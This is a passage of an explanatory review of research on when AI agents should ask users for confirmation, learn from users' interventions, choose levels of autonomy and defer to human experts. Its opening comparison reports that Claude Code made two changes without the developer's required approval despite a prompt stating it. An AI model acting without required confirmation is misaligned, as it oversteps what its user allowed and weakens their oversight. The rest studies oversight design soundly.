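| Cautious, Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 |
| Cautious, Claude Code with written rules | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| Permissive, Hedwig | none required | 4 |
| Permissive, Claude Code with written rules | none required | 0 |

Claude Code made two changes without checking with the developer first, even though its prompt correctly stated the developer's preference and explicitly required the check. For the cautious developer, Hedwig is better if missing a required question is worse than asking a needless one. Shukla and colleagues argue that it is, since an extra question takes about two seconds. For the permissive developer, Hedwig is just more annoying. Shukla and colleagues chose to have it keep asking about some things, such as reading a file for the first time, however much the developer trusts it.

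Eleven operations and two imaginary developers are too few to rank the two approaches. Shukla and colleagues also replayed the 20 decisions three times to get a stable classifier, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the counting method, 20 agreements in a row give a probability of 0.955. Counting each one three times raises it to 0.984, enough to pass a stricter threshold without any new answers from the user.

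## Learning from the moments when users step in

An agent that learns only from users' answers learns only about the decisions it asks about. An intervention, which is a user's unrequested pause, correction or takeover while the agent is working, can reveal that the user cares about a decision the agent hadn't recognized as important to them. If Friday announces that its user will miss a meeting and the user immediately retracts the announcement, Friday learns something it had never asked about.

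The absence of an intervention is much weaker evidence. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions in which open-source developers worked with coding agents. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but in 45.7% they let it finish and then corrected its work, rejected it or reported a failure. They objected afterwards about ten times as often as they interrupted, so an agent that counted each uninterrupted step as approved would greatly overestimate how well it was doing.

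### One action, several reasons

Suppose Friday starts to postpone the 3:00 meeting by fifteen minutes, and the user stops it. Friday may have made an error, perhaps because the user left the GPS device in a colleague's car and is already in the building. The user may have a preference missing from Friday's model, such as cancelling meetings with this group instead of delaying them. Or the user may agree with the delay but want to tell the division director personally.

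After an error, Friday should look for the cause and lower its estimate of its own accuracy in similar situations. After discovering a preference, it should change the outcome it predicts, and it may then need to ask less often. If users want to make the decision themselves, Friday should raise d, the loss from bypassing the user, and ask next time.

Confusing these reasons can make Friday's decisions worse. Suppose the user stops the delay and personally cancels the meeting with the director. If Friday records only that the user prefers cancelling, it may cancel the next meeting with the director on its own, which the user would probably strongly object to. If Friday treats a GPS fault as a wish to decide in person, it will keep handing the user a chore they would happily leave to it.

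What the user does next gives some clues. A user who stops Friday and then sends the same fifteen-minute delay probably wanted to send it themselves. Correcting a fact points out an error, while choosing a different action on the same facts more likely reveals a preference. When the clues are unclear, Friday could ask whether to act differently next time or leave such decisions to the user. Asking then is probably not very disruptive, because the user is already paying attention.

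Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. This category includes both errors and things the agent had no way to know. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, users wanted to take the next step themselves, for example by testing or deploying the code, and in another 7% they had received enough help to continue alone. Only a minority of programmers' interruptions come from wanting to do the step themselves, but there are enough of them that an agent shouldn't treat every interruption as a complaint about quality.

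In another 5% of interruptions, users changed the requirements partway through the task. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), a test of web agents, includes users who correct a mistaken request or withdraw a detail they had asked for. An agent that had followed the original request should switch to the revised one, but it has no reason to lower its estimate of its own accuracy.

### Which interventions should have a lasting effect

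*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats an intervention as a response to the current situation that is not intended to change the system permanently. A learning agent has to draw lasting conclusions from interventions, but it can easily overgeneralize. For example, a user who once takes over a booking because the website is broken has not expressed a general wish to make bookings.

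Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, built a filter for user feedback into VibeTrace, a coding system that lets users return to an earlier step and send the agent in another direction. A language model scores each piece of feedback on whether it would apply beyond the current task, whether it implies a concrete improvement, and whether the agent could reuse it safely. If the scores are high enough, the model writes a general instruction, such as to inspect the existing code before editing it.

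After learning from 30 programming tasks, the agent solved 68% of 20 new ones, averaged over five runs, compared with 65% for an agent that had learned nothing. The difference is three successes in 100 attempts. No users were involved; the feedback came from the benchmark's checking program and, after a failure, was always the same general hint to look harder for the root cause. This is weak evidence about learning from real interventions, which are more varied and sometimes wrong.

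An agent can also store the condition under which a user objected. *SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) uses language models to extract from a recorded session what the user wanted, what would satisfy the user, and what prompted each request. Suppose the user objected when an agent saved its changes too early. A simulated user built from this record raises the same objection to a new agent only if that agent also saves too early.

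Kim and colleagues tested the idea on 89 recorded sessions. They told one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them, then scored each on how much of the work it finished and how many messages it needed from the simulated user. With the reason-based simulated user, the agent that avoided those actions had a 66.3% win rate, counting ties as half a win. With a simulated user that followed a script of the recorded messages, its win rate was 55.6%, which was not significantly better than chance. Recording reasons therefore seems to help in situations that the original session did not contain. However, in about half of its replays, the reason-based simulated user also asked for work that the real user had never requested.

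### Four styles of supervision

*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, February 2026) presents CowCorpus, the most detailed public record of when people step in. Twenty people aged 20 to 30 each completed 20 web tasks with CowPilot, a browser extension running on GPT-4o. Everyone did the same ten tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for at most $2,000, and chose the other ten themselves. CowPilot highlighted each action before taking it, and users could let it proceed, pause it or take over at any point.

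The resulting 400 records show, step by step, who acted and when the user paused, resumed or overrode the agent. Guo and colleagues report 2,748 agent steps and 1,476 human steps in total, but their averages per task imply only about 500 human steps. The shared tasks averaged 7.1 agent steps and 1.6 human steps, and the tasks people chose averaged 6.1 and 0.9.

Participants described the same mix of reasons for stepping in as the programmers. Some corrected an agent that had clicked the wrong thing or was repeating the same steps without progress. Some noticed a preference only when the agent went against it, such as when it chose a brand of toothpaste they didn't want and they hadn't thought to specify one. Others took over because the agent couldn't handle a menu or a captcha, or because they feared a mistake they couldn't undo. The step labels record when users stepped in but not their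 reasons.

Guo and colleagues summarize each user with four measures:

- *Frequency* is the number of interventions divided by the total number of steps. Several human steps in a row count as one intervention.
- *Intensity* is the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps.
- *Position* is how far through the task the human steps come, on average.
- *Handback rate* is the share of interventions after which the agent acts again.

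Suppose a task takes ten steps, and the user takes steps 5, 6 and 10. That is two interventions, so the frequency is 0.2. The intensity is 3/7, or about 0.43, the average position is 0.7, and the handback rate is 0.5 because the task ended with the user in control. The handback rate is flawed because a user who corrects only the final click gets the same score as one who takes over for good.

A standard clustering method, k-means, then sorted the 20 users into four groups.

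| Style | How often the user steps in | When | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | The user tends to keep control |
| Hands-on | Often, and for many steps | Fairly late | User and agent alternate |
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | No clear pattern | The agent finishes most tasks alone |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | The user consistently hands control back |

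K-means produces as many groups as the researcher requests, in this case four. The groups averaged only five people, so people in other offices or age groups might divide quite differently. The styles also describe what users do without explaining why. A Takeover user may enjoy finishing the job or may have given up on the agent, and only the second would want a better agent to keep going.

Users' styles of oversight can also change. Anthropic found that people with about ten sessions behind them interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. The experienced users also more often let it run without approving individual actions, so they had apparently moved from checking each step in advance to watching and stepping in. An agent that interpreted the extra interruptions as a loss of trust would start asking for approvals that these users had chosen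 to stop giving.

### Scoring a prediction of something rare

Guo and colleagues next trained models to predict, before each agent step, whether the user would intervene. The model receives the task history, a screenshot, a text description of the page and the agent's proposed action, and it outputs either "ask the user" or "continue". They excluded the Hands-off group, which had no interventions to predict. This left 1,247 steps for training and 251 for testing. Users intervened at 37 of the test steps.

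The main result is that fine-tuning models (training them further) on the CowCorpus records raised their step accuracy by 61.4 to 63.4 percentage points. Step accuracy is the share of steps that a model classifies correctly. It rose from 0.239 to 0.853 for Gemma 27B, an open model from Google, and from 0.183 to 0.817 for the smaller LLaVA 8B.

However, a program that always outputs "continue" also scores 0.853, because users didn't intervene at 214 of the 251 steps. It would show the same 61.4-point improvement over the untuned Gemma without learning anything. The untuned model scored badly because its output at almost every step was to ask the user.

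For rare events, it is more useful to look separately at how many the model catches and how many false alarms it raises. *Recall* is the share of real interventions that the model flags. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are right. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The tuned Gemma flagged 16 steps and was right about 8 of them, which gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 8/37 (0.216) and an F1 of 0.302. Its 8 correct flags and 8 false alarms cancel out in step accuracy, so it ties with the program that never flags anything. The counts below follow from the precision, recall and accuracy that Guo and colleagues report.

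| Predictor | Interventions caught (of 37) | False alarms (of 214) | Step accuracy | F1 | Timing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0 | 0.853 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ask | 37 | 214 | 0.147 | 0.257 | 0.151 |
| Gemma 27B, untuned | 34 | 188 | 0.239 | 0.264 | 0.187 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 36 | 0.741 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12 | 55 | 0.681 | 0.231 | 0.293 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 21 | 74 | 0.641 | 0.318 | 0.243 |
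| Gemma 27B, tuned | 8 | 8 | 0.853 | 0.302 | 0.303 |

A designer needs both trivial baselines to interpret a model's scores. A system that never asks can have high accuracy and still be worthless, and one that always asks gets an F1 of 0.257 without any skill. GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet had lower F1 scores than always asking, and the tuned Gemma scored only slightly higher.

Fine-tuning did help, since the tuned Gemma caught as many interventions as GPT-4o with less than a quarter of the false alarms. But it missed 29 of the 37 interventions, and with so few cases its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 37%. The comparison also includes only older commercial models, so it can't show how current ones would do.

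Even F1 doesn't determine which predictor an agent should use, because the choice also depends on how much questions bother the user. Suppose each question subtracts c from the agent's value to the user, and each intervention the agent anticipates adds s. The tuned Gemma is then worth 8s − 16c, Gemini 21s − 95c, and always asking 37s − 251c. Among the predictors in the table, never asking is best if s is less than twice c. The tuned Gemma is best from there up to about six times c, and Gemini from about six to ten times. Beyond that, asking at every step is best, provided questions don't become more annoying as they accumulate. A predictor that output a reliable probability of intervention could be used across the whole range, because the agent could ask whenever the probability exceeded c/s.

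The timing score tries to measure whether a model flags the right moment. For each real intervention, the published formula is

score = σ(h − 0.2 × Σ d²) / σ(1)

where h is 1 if the model flagged that exact step and 0 if it didn't, and d is how many steps too early each false alarm came. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A model that flags only the right step scores 1. If it also raised a false alarm three steps earlier, it scores 0.42.

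As printed, this formula would give 0.68 to a model that never flags anything, more than twice the best score in the table. Guo and colleagues report 0 for that policy, so their program presumably handles misses differently. The tuned Gemma's lead over Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.303 to 0.293, is too small to mean much. Claude's score fell to 0.164 when it reasoned before answering, and to 0.149 when the prompt included two examples instead.

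A more basic problem is that the step at which a user intervenes isn't always the best time to ask. Someone who cares about toothpaste brands would probably prefer to be asked before the agent picks one, but asking one step early counts as a false alarm. *FLUID* (2026), which is about assistants that guide people through physical tasks, uses a window instead. Its annotators mark when the first signs of a problem appear, when the evidence is sufficient and when help would come too late. The same approach would work for questions to a web user, though someone would have to judge where each window begins and ends.

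### Matching the model to the style

Guo and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate LLaVA 8B model on each of the three styles that included interventions. By the timing score, the Hands-on and Collaborative models each did best on their own group. For Takeover users, the Hands-on model did better than the Takeover model.

The likely reason is a lack of data. The Takeover group had 11 intervention steps out of 131, compared with 37 out of 296 for the Hands-on group. A user who rarely steps in gives an agent little to learn from, so borrowing a model from people who step in often can help, much as a prior from similar users helped Friday. But the borrowed model may ask such a user too often at first. Hands-off users are a harder problem because the agent can't tell whether they are satisfied or just not watching.

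To test the predictions in use, Guo and colleagues built PlowPilot, a version of CowPilot that prompts the user only when the model expects an intervention. They invited all 20 original participants back, but only four came, so they recruited 12 new people. Everyone did 10 set tasks and 10 of their own, then rated the system from 1 to 7 on six questions about things such as effort, control and speed. The average rating was 36.8% higher than the original participants had given CowPilot. The rating for whether the agent had saved them time, for example, rose from 4.05 to 5.25.

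This comparison is weaker than it sounds. Twelve of the 16 people had never used CowPilot, so it mostly compares different people at different times. The four who returned may also have liked the first version more than those who didn't. Guo and colleagues justify combining the groups by finding no significant difference between them, but a test with only four people in one group could easily miss a real difference. On two of the six questions the p-value was between 0.01 and 0.05, which most researchers would count as significant.

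The study also can't show that good predictions caused the improvement, because people may have liked that PlowPilot asked less often. Guo and colleagues could have separated the two explanations by giving another group a version that asked as often as PlowPilot but at random moments. The second explanation is quite plausible, since the best model in the offline test missed most interventions.

### Learning which robot an operator would choose

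An earlier method, from *Scaled Autonomy* (Swamy, Reddy and colleagues, 2019), does not treat every uninterrupted step as evidence that the user was content. In the paper's setting, one operator supervises a fleet of robots and can steer only one at a time. The operator may ignore a struggling robot because another is in worse trouble, so a model that infers the first robot was fine because the operator didn't step in would be wrong.

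Swamy and colleagues instead treat each choice as a comparison. Every robot's state s has a score φ(s) for how useful it would be to take control there, and the operator chooses robot i with probability

P(i) = exp(φ(sᵢ)) / Σ exp(φ(sⱼ))

where the sum covers the whole fleet. If four robots have scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0, the operator chooses them with probabilities of about 61%, 22%, 8% and 8%. The second robot usually goes unchosen, but the model can still learn that it needs help more than the last two.

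Each robot's score depends only on its own state, so a model trained on a small fleet also works on a larger one. The operator first steers a single robot to teach the robots basic autonomous behavior. The operator then supervises four robots, few enough to watch at once, while a small neural network learns the scores from the operator's choices. With twelve robots, the system scores each one and switches the operator to the robot with the highest score. Finally, the robots can learn from what the operator did after taking control.

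Swamy and colleagues first tested this with a simulated operator in a video game where robots had to cross three rooms, avoid hazards and collect health packs. Each robot's true score was the gain in expected reward from having the operator steer it instead of letting it steer itself, much like the difference between the user's decision quality and Friday's. With twelve robots, the learned model picked the same robot as the true score 79% of the time, compared with 32% for a model that treated every unchosen robot as not needing help and about 8% for random choice.

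Twelve people then supervised twelve robots in the same game, both with and without the system choosing for them. The fleet earned significantly more reward with the system's help. Participants' agreement that guiding the robots was easy rose from 2.9 to 4.5 on a seven-point scale. They also felt more successful, but the difference was no longer significant once they had seen their game scores. The learned models differed between people: one person's gave higher scores to robots near the goal and another's to robots near health packs, in each case where that person's robots tended to fail.

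In a pilot, Swamy and colleagues highlighted the robot that most needed attention and let the operator choose whether to switch to it. People found this confusing and preferred to be switched automatically. They were happy to let the system choose the robot while they kept control of the steering, so users may want to make some decisions in a task themselves and leave others to the system.

The method also worked in a small demonstration with three real robots, although one of the researchers was the driver. It depends on the operator making good choices when there are only four robots to watch, and on wanting the same things when there are twelve. It also assumes that the operator is always steering one of the robots, so the scores need only rank them. Friday's user has other work to do, and Friday must decide whether a meeting deserves the user's attention at all. (Sharing one person among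 several agents raises the same question.)

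## Learning how much autonomy each situation allows

Knowing what users want, and which decisions they want to keep, doesn't show whether the person or the system would carry out a task better. Someone riding in a self-driving car may want it to get past a parked truck without their help, even if they would handle the maneuver better. Zilberstein lists three advantages a person may have over a system: a better understanding of the situation, as drivers often have; an ability the system lacks, such as climbing stairs; or more skill at something both can do, such as removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. These advantages change as people learn, get tired or switch from another task.

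An agent can learn how much autonomy a person allows it in each situation from that person's approvals and overrides. If someone later checks the answers, the agent can also compare its accuracy with the person's.

### Four levels of autonomy

*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) takes the first approach. Its planner chooses an action and a level of autonomy together. The paper defines a system's competence in a situation as the level of autonomy that would have the lowest expected cost if the system knew exactly how likely the person was to give each response.

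| Level | What the person does | Possible feedback | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomy | Performs the action | None | The person's action takes effect |
| Verified | Approves or refuses beforehand | Approval or disapproval | The system acts if approved, and otherwise stays where it is |
| Supervised | Watches, ready to take over | Override or no override | The system acts unless the person takes over |
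| Unsupervised | Nothing | None | The system acts |

A feedback model estimates how likely each human response is for every situation, action and level of autonomy. It doesn't predict how long the person will take to respond, which Basich and colleagues leave to research on transfers of control.

An autonomy profile lists the levels the system may use for each action in each situation. *Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2022), the journal version, gives examples of fixed limits. A car might not be allowed to drive itself in a school zone, or to hand control to a drowsy driver. Other limits are provisional, and the system can ask to relax them as it gains experience.

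The planner solves a Markov decision process in which every action comes with a level. The state includes the level the system last used, because a driver who is already watching may be less likely to override. For a supervised action, the expected total cost is

cost now + P(no override) × (expected later cost if the system acts) + P(override) × (expected later cost if the person takes over)

where the cost now includes the person's effort. Since the plan covers the whole task, learning about the person can change the route as well as the level. A simulated delivery robot could learn to go around a parking lot to avoid crosswalks with poor visibility, and a simulated car learned to avoid downtown Amherst, Massachusetts, where it would have needed too much help.

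### The learning loop

The system learns by repeating five steps:

1. It computes the policy with the lowest expected cost, using only the levels in its autonomy profile.
2. It takes the planned action at the planned level.
3. It records whether the person approved, refused, overrode it or did nothing.
4. It updates the feedback model.
5. Occasionally it considers a neighboring level, favoring levels with lower predicted costs. If the profile doesn't include that level, the system asks the person for permission and adds it only if they agree.

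Basich and colleagues call the last step gated exploration. Without it, a system that always asked for approval would never learn how often the person would override it if it acted under supervision.

Suppose a car keeps meeting parked trucks that block its lane. In the journal article's navigation simulation, driving manually has a cost of 10 for the driver. Asking for approval has a cost of 2, plus 3 if the driver refuses, and supervision has a cost of 1, plus 10 if the driver takes over. If the driver passes the truck manually after a refusal, and we ignore the costs of the maneuver itself, the expected cost is 2 + 13 × P(refusal) for asking and 1 + 10 × P(override) for supervision.

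The car starts with both probabilities at 50% and updates them with the counting method used earlier for Friday. At first, its profile allows only manual driving, which has a cost of 10, or asking, which has an expected cost of 8.5, so it asks.

| Truck | Level | Driver's response | Expected cost of that level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verified | Approves | 6.3 |
| 2 | Verified | Approves | 5.3 |
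| 3 | Supervised | Doesn't intervene | 4.3 |
| 4 | Supervised | Takes over | 6.0 |
| 5 | Verified | Approves | 4.6 |

After the second truck, the car asks to try the maneuver under supervision, and the driver agrees. After the override at the fourth truck, supervision has a higher expected cost than asking, so the car goes back to asking.

Now suppose the driver took over at the fourth truck because a queue was forming behind the car, and nobody was waiting on the other four occasions. If the car's model included queues, the expected cost of supervision would be 4.3 with nobody behind and 7.7 with a queue. The car could then pass under supervision when nobody is behind, since 4.3 is slightly lower than the expected cost of asking, 4.6.

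Unsupervised driving places no burden on the driver in this model, so the planner will tend to favor it. The planner also accounts for risks such as a crash, but only as accurately as its model of the road allows. Basich and colleagues assume that the driver understands the car well enough to stop it from attempting anything it can't do.

### What the system converges to

Basich and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the system will use the best level in every situation if it follows gated exploration and four conditions hold:

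- The person responds to the same situation in the same way, apart from a little noise.
- The probabilities of their responses are fixed and depend only on the current state, action and level.
- The system keeps receiving feedback on every action in every situation.
- The system can reach the best level through a series of neighboring levels, all of which the person would allow.

They also prove that a system that starts with only levels the person would allow will never go beyond them.

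Both guarantees depend on the person's judgment. A driver who wrongly distrusts the car will keep its competence low, and one who trusts it too much may let it do something dangerous. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) points out that the convergence result doesn't show that the system reaches a good level of competence.

Fixed probabilities are also doubtful, because people change their minds as they watch a system work. Basich and colleagues expect people's responses to eventually stabilize if the system's abilities stay the same. Assuming constant abilities is reasonable for a robot with fixed software, but much less so for an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months.

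### Simulated people and two real drivers

In the 2020 simulations, a delivery robot had to learn which crosswalks and doors it could handle alone. When it repeated the same delivery, it asked for approval for 46% of its actions on the first run. By the 150th run, it never asked for approval, performing 87.5% of its actions unsupervised and leaving the rest to the person. It needed about 275 pieces of feedback to reach nearly the best level of autonomy in every situation it could still encounter. With random deliveries, it needed about 375 to reach that level across the whole campus.

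A simulated car learning to pass obstacles reached the best autonomy level in almost 90% of situations after fewer than 60 pieces of feedback, and ended up passing without supervision. This would be weak evidence for letting a real car enter the oncoming lane unsupervised. By the counting method, even 60 approvals in a row for the same maneuver would leave a 1.6% chance of an objection next time, and here the feedback was spread over many situations. The later journal version used stricter rules for exploration and needed slightly more than 100 pieces of feedback.

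In the journal article's navigation task, the car lowered its costs on one route after fewer than 40 pieces of feedback. A simulated driver who responded consistently 80% of the time had to give roughly twice as much feedback as one who was consistent 90% of the time.

The evidence from real people is much more limited. Basich and colleagues analyzed when two safety drivers braked or accelerated to override a prototype car. They correlated the overrides with eleven features in the car's model, and the patterns differed between the drivers. According to the text, no correlation exceeded 0.4 in magnitude, but the published table includes one of 0.55. Either way, no single feature explained the overrides well.

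Their remedy is to look for situations where the system has plenty of feedback but still can't predict the person's response. The system searches its unused sensor data for features that would improve the prediction, tests them on held-out feedback, and adds the best one to its model. For example, a robot might find that a person approves half of its attempts to open doors. Once it accounts for whether each door is light or heavy, it may find that the person approves every attempt on a light door and refuses every attempt on a heavy one.

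The researchers tested this with simulated drivers who cared about things missing from the car's model, such as bad weather or a vehicle waiting behind. In the obstacle task, the improved system reached the best level of autonomy in all or nearly all the situations it visited, with fewer than 50 pieces of feedback. The original system learned to hand over control in many situations where it could have continued alone.

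In these tests the extra features affected only the drivers' responses, not how well the car could drive. The system was therefore learning about comfort and trust, and its "competence" in bad weather was little indication of whether the driver would do better.

### Learning who is more likely to be right

*Learning to defer* directly compares the model's accuracy with the person's. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) developed it from rejection learning, in which a model declines to answer when its confidence is low and incurs a fixed penalty each time. The paper replaced the fixed penalty with the loss from the person's own decision on that case. If a model is poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment but the doctor is even worse, the model should make the diagnosis despite its uncertainty.

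Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a predictor h together with a rule r that decides who answers. Each training case has an input x, the correct answer y and the person's answer m. If r(x) is 0 the predictor answers, and if it is 1 the person does. The loss is

L(h, r) = E[(1 − r(x)) × 1(h(x) ≠ y) + r(x) × 1(m ≠ y)]

where 1(·) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. This is simply the error rate of whoever makes the decision. It is lowest when the system defers if the person's chance of being right on that kind of case is at least as high as the chance of the predictor's best answer. If the best answer has a 70% chance of being right, the system should defer to a doctor who is right 80% of the time on such cases, but not to one who is right 60% of the time.

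The error rate is hard to minimize directly, because a small change to a neural network usually doesn't change any of its answers. Mozannar and Sontag therefore treat "defer" as one more possible answer and use a smoother loss:

loss = −log p(y) − 1(m = y) × log p(defer)

The network's probabilities p add up to 1 across the answers and "defer". The training loss rewards a higher probability for the correct answer and, if the person was right, for deferring too. If the person is right with probability P, the loss is lowest when p(defer) = P/(1 + P) and each answer's p is its true probability divided by 1 + P. In the example with the better doctor, the best answer gets 0.7/1.8 = 0.39 and deferring gets 0.8/1.8 = 0.44, so the system defers.

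### Why the predictor and the rule are trained together

A simpler approach is to train the predictor first, estimate the person's accuracy separately, and then compare the two. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this leads to the same decisions. But a limited model may waste capacity on cases the person will handle anyway.

Suppose there are two kinds of case, the person is always right on one kind, and the predictor can only separate answers with a straight line. A predictor trained on all the cases may find a line that suits neither kind. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the first kind to the person and fit the second well. In 200 simulated problems like this, Mozannar and Sontag's joint method was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, but only when they set the predictor's training to ignore cases the person had got right.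 With the standard loss above, the joint method did no better.

Joint training also helped when data were scarce. With 2,000 training images and a simulated person who knew five of ten categories perfectly, the jointly trained system was right 70.1% of the time, compared with 62.3% for the separately trained one.

Another test simulated an average annotator from real people's labels. Joint training reached 96.3% accuracy and separate training 95.1%, but the jointly trained system deferred on 48% of images and the separately trained one on 21%. The joint system therefore asked about 23 extra questions for each additional error it avoided. The basic loss ignores the person's time, but Mozannar and Sontag's method can include a penalty for consulting the person, which an office assistant would need.

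Combining a person and a classifier can also make a system less fair. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, a classifier's rate of wrongly flagging harmless tweets was 22.6 percentage points higher for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. For the simulated person, the gap was 3 points. When separately trained confidence scores determined which of them judged each tweet, the gap rose to 44.9 points.

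### When deferring affects later decisions

The loss above treats every case as independent. But in a longer task, deferring can change what happens next. A driver who takes the wheel may choose another road, and a radiologist who reads one scan will be more tired for the next.

Suppose a radiologist is right 95% of the time on the first scan they read and 80% on the second. The model is right 90% of the time on the first scan to arrive and 60% on the second. The one-step rule defers to the radiologist both times and gets 0.95 + 0.80 = 1.75 scans right on average. If the model reads the first scan and the radiologist reads only the second, the average is 0.90 + 0.95 = 1.85.

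A sequential system should therefore compare the total expected loss after deferring with the total after acting. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes two methods that plan this way. Sequential Learning-to-Defer (Joshi and colleagues, 2023) builds a model of how the task unfolds and uses reinforcement learning to decide when to defer. A method by Zhang and colleagues (2026) models how a person's accuracy changes with the amount of work they have already done. Both methods are closer to Friday's planner than to the one-step loss, but they must learn quantities that Friday's designers mostly set by hand.

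### People who change

Mou and colleagues' method tracks changes in a person's accuracy but doesn't plan how to spread out their work. They cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning. A system that learned only the radiologists' average accuracy would defer to them too little in the early morning and too much later.

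Their system passes each case through a recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary of what has happened so far. The network also receives the result of the person's most recently checked answer. The system still defers when the person is more likely to be right, but its estimate of the person's accuracy can now change from case to case.

The researchers simulated image labelers whose accuracy followed that of three real annotators. Over sequences of 50 images, the new method raised average accuracy from 90.4% to 93.7% for the first annotator, from 91.5% to 93.7% for the second and from 93.9% to 94.8% for the third. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, though the smallest was not statistically significant. The method also did better than standard learning to defer on chest X-rays and hate speech. In those tests, the people were simulated and the researchers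 had exaggerated the radiologists' drift.

Most of the benefit came from learning when the annotator usually got worse. Removing all feedback on the annotator's recent answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points. Feedback helped more when the annotator departed from the usual pattern, but it still added at most about 0.6 points in the reported tests. These results support learning a person's daily routine more strongly than detecting unusually bad days.

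A system that stops deferring to a tired person also can't detect when they have recovered, because it gets evidence of their accuracy only when it defers. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring occasionally to check. Sharing work among several people adds a complication, because their availability can change as well as their skill. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes tests in which both change over time.

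The system has no history for a new person. Madras and colleagues suggest training on decisions from many people, since people tend to make similar mistakes. Tailor and colleagues' 2024 method, which Mou and colleagues also describe, trains a system to adapt to people it hasn't encountered. These methods can give the system a better starting point, but they carry the same risk as Friday's borrowed prior if the new person is unusual.

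### Permission and accuracy

| | Competence-aware systems | Learning to defer |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A planning model of the task, and one person's approvals, refusals and overrides | Past cases with the correct answer and the person's answer |
| Looks ahead | Yes, over the whole task | Only in sequential versions |
| What it learns about the person | What they allow, for whatever reason | How often they are right |

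A competence-aware system collects its data during ordinary use, and tens or hundreds of responses were enough in simulation. Learning to defer usually requires far more data, and someone has to establish the correct answers. The test with the average annotator used people's labels for 5,000 images to estimate their accuracy on 50,000 others. Mou and colleagues warn that an employer could use such records to monitor workers.

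The right method for Friday depends on the decision. Friday can check afterwards whether the user arrived by 3:00, so it could learn how far to trust the user's predictions and defer accordingly. The user is always right about whether they want to attend, so learning to defer would send every such question to them unless asking carried a penalty. With a penalty, learning to defer gives the same threshold as the earlier rule for weighing one question against one action.

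The two methods can also disagree. Suppose a driver enjoys driving and always takes over from the car, but is worse than the car at passing trucks. A competence-aware system with the costs above would learn to give the driver control, while one that learned to defer would keep control. To weigh the driver's enjoyment against the extra risk, a designer could subtract d, the loss from bypassing the user, from the cost of consulting the user in Mozannar and Sontag's loss. The system can't learn d from the record of correct answers, so it would have to estimate d from what the driver allows and when the driver takes over.

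## Rationing questions over time and across agents

The one-step rule judges a question by its benefit to a single decision, so it undervalues answers the agent can reuse. Suppose Friday is 97% sure that its user would rather delay meetings with a certain client than cancel them. As before, a right action is worth 10, a wrong one −30, and a question subtracts 2. Acting is worth 8.8 and asking 8, so Friday should act if it considers only one meeting.

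Suppose the same problem will come up at 20 later meetings, and one answer settles them all. If Friday asks first, it can expect 8 + 20 × 10 = 208 points. If it acts on its guess every time, it can expect 21 × 8.8 = 184.8. Guessing would probably earn 210 points, but there is a 3% chance that Friday is wrong at all 21 meetings and loses 630. Even with only one later meeting, asking is better, by 18 points to 17.6.

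This comparison assumes that acting reveals nothing about the user's preference. If the user always complained after the first wrong delay, Friday could act without asking and still get the later meetings right. Acting first would then be worth 8.8 + 20 × 10 = 208.8, slightly more than asking. Users complain about some mistakes and ignore others, so most real cases probably fall between these two.

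An agent that considers only the current task when deciding whether to ask may never learn a useful preference. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow*, give the example of a travel agent that doesn't know which seat its user likes. Knowing would add 0.05 to the value of each booking, while asking subtracts 0.15. Asking therefore loses 0.10 on any single flight, so the agent never asks, even though the answer would have added 0.20 over four flights.

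Their method estimates the value of learning each missing preference across future tasks. For each type of task, such as booking a flight, it takes three sample tasks and calculates how much knowing the preference would improve the agent's choice. It multiplies this gain by the expected number of such tasks, then subtracts the effort of answering and the risk of disclosing personal information.

In a test with 180 simulated users, 576 missing preferences were worth learning over 20 tasks and not too burdensome to ask about. Of these, 198 (34.4%) were worth learning only because they could be reused. A rule that counted only the benefit to the current task learned 10 of the 198, and the new method learned 159. That was too many, since an ideal planner that knew every answer and every future task learned only 89. The ideal planner also never needed to ask before a preference first mattered.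 Friday therefore doesn't need to give new users a long questionnaire. It can wait until the first late meeting with the client, as long as it considers future meetings when deciding whether to ask.

The overall benefit was small. Among the 120 users with preferences of this kind, the method scored 13.73 over 20 tasks after costs, compared with 13.46 for the current-task rule. Across all users and ten tasks, the difference was 0.09 points and could have been due to chance. Asking about everything was much worse than asking nothing. The method also used a language model to forecast which tasks would come up, but assuming that all task types were equally likely worked just as well.

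The simulated users always answered precisely and never changed their minds. If a real user's preference lasts for only five meetings, Friday should count five uses instead of 20.

### Questions as steps in a plan

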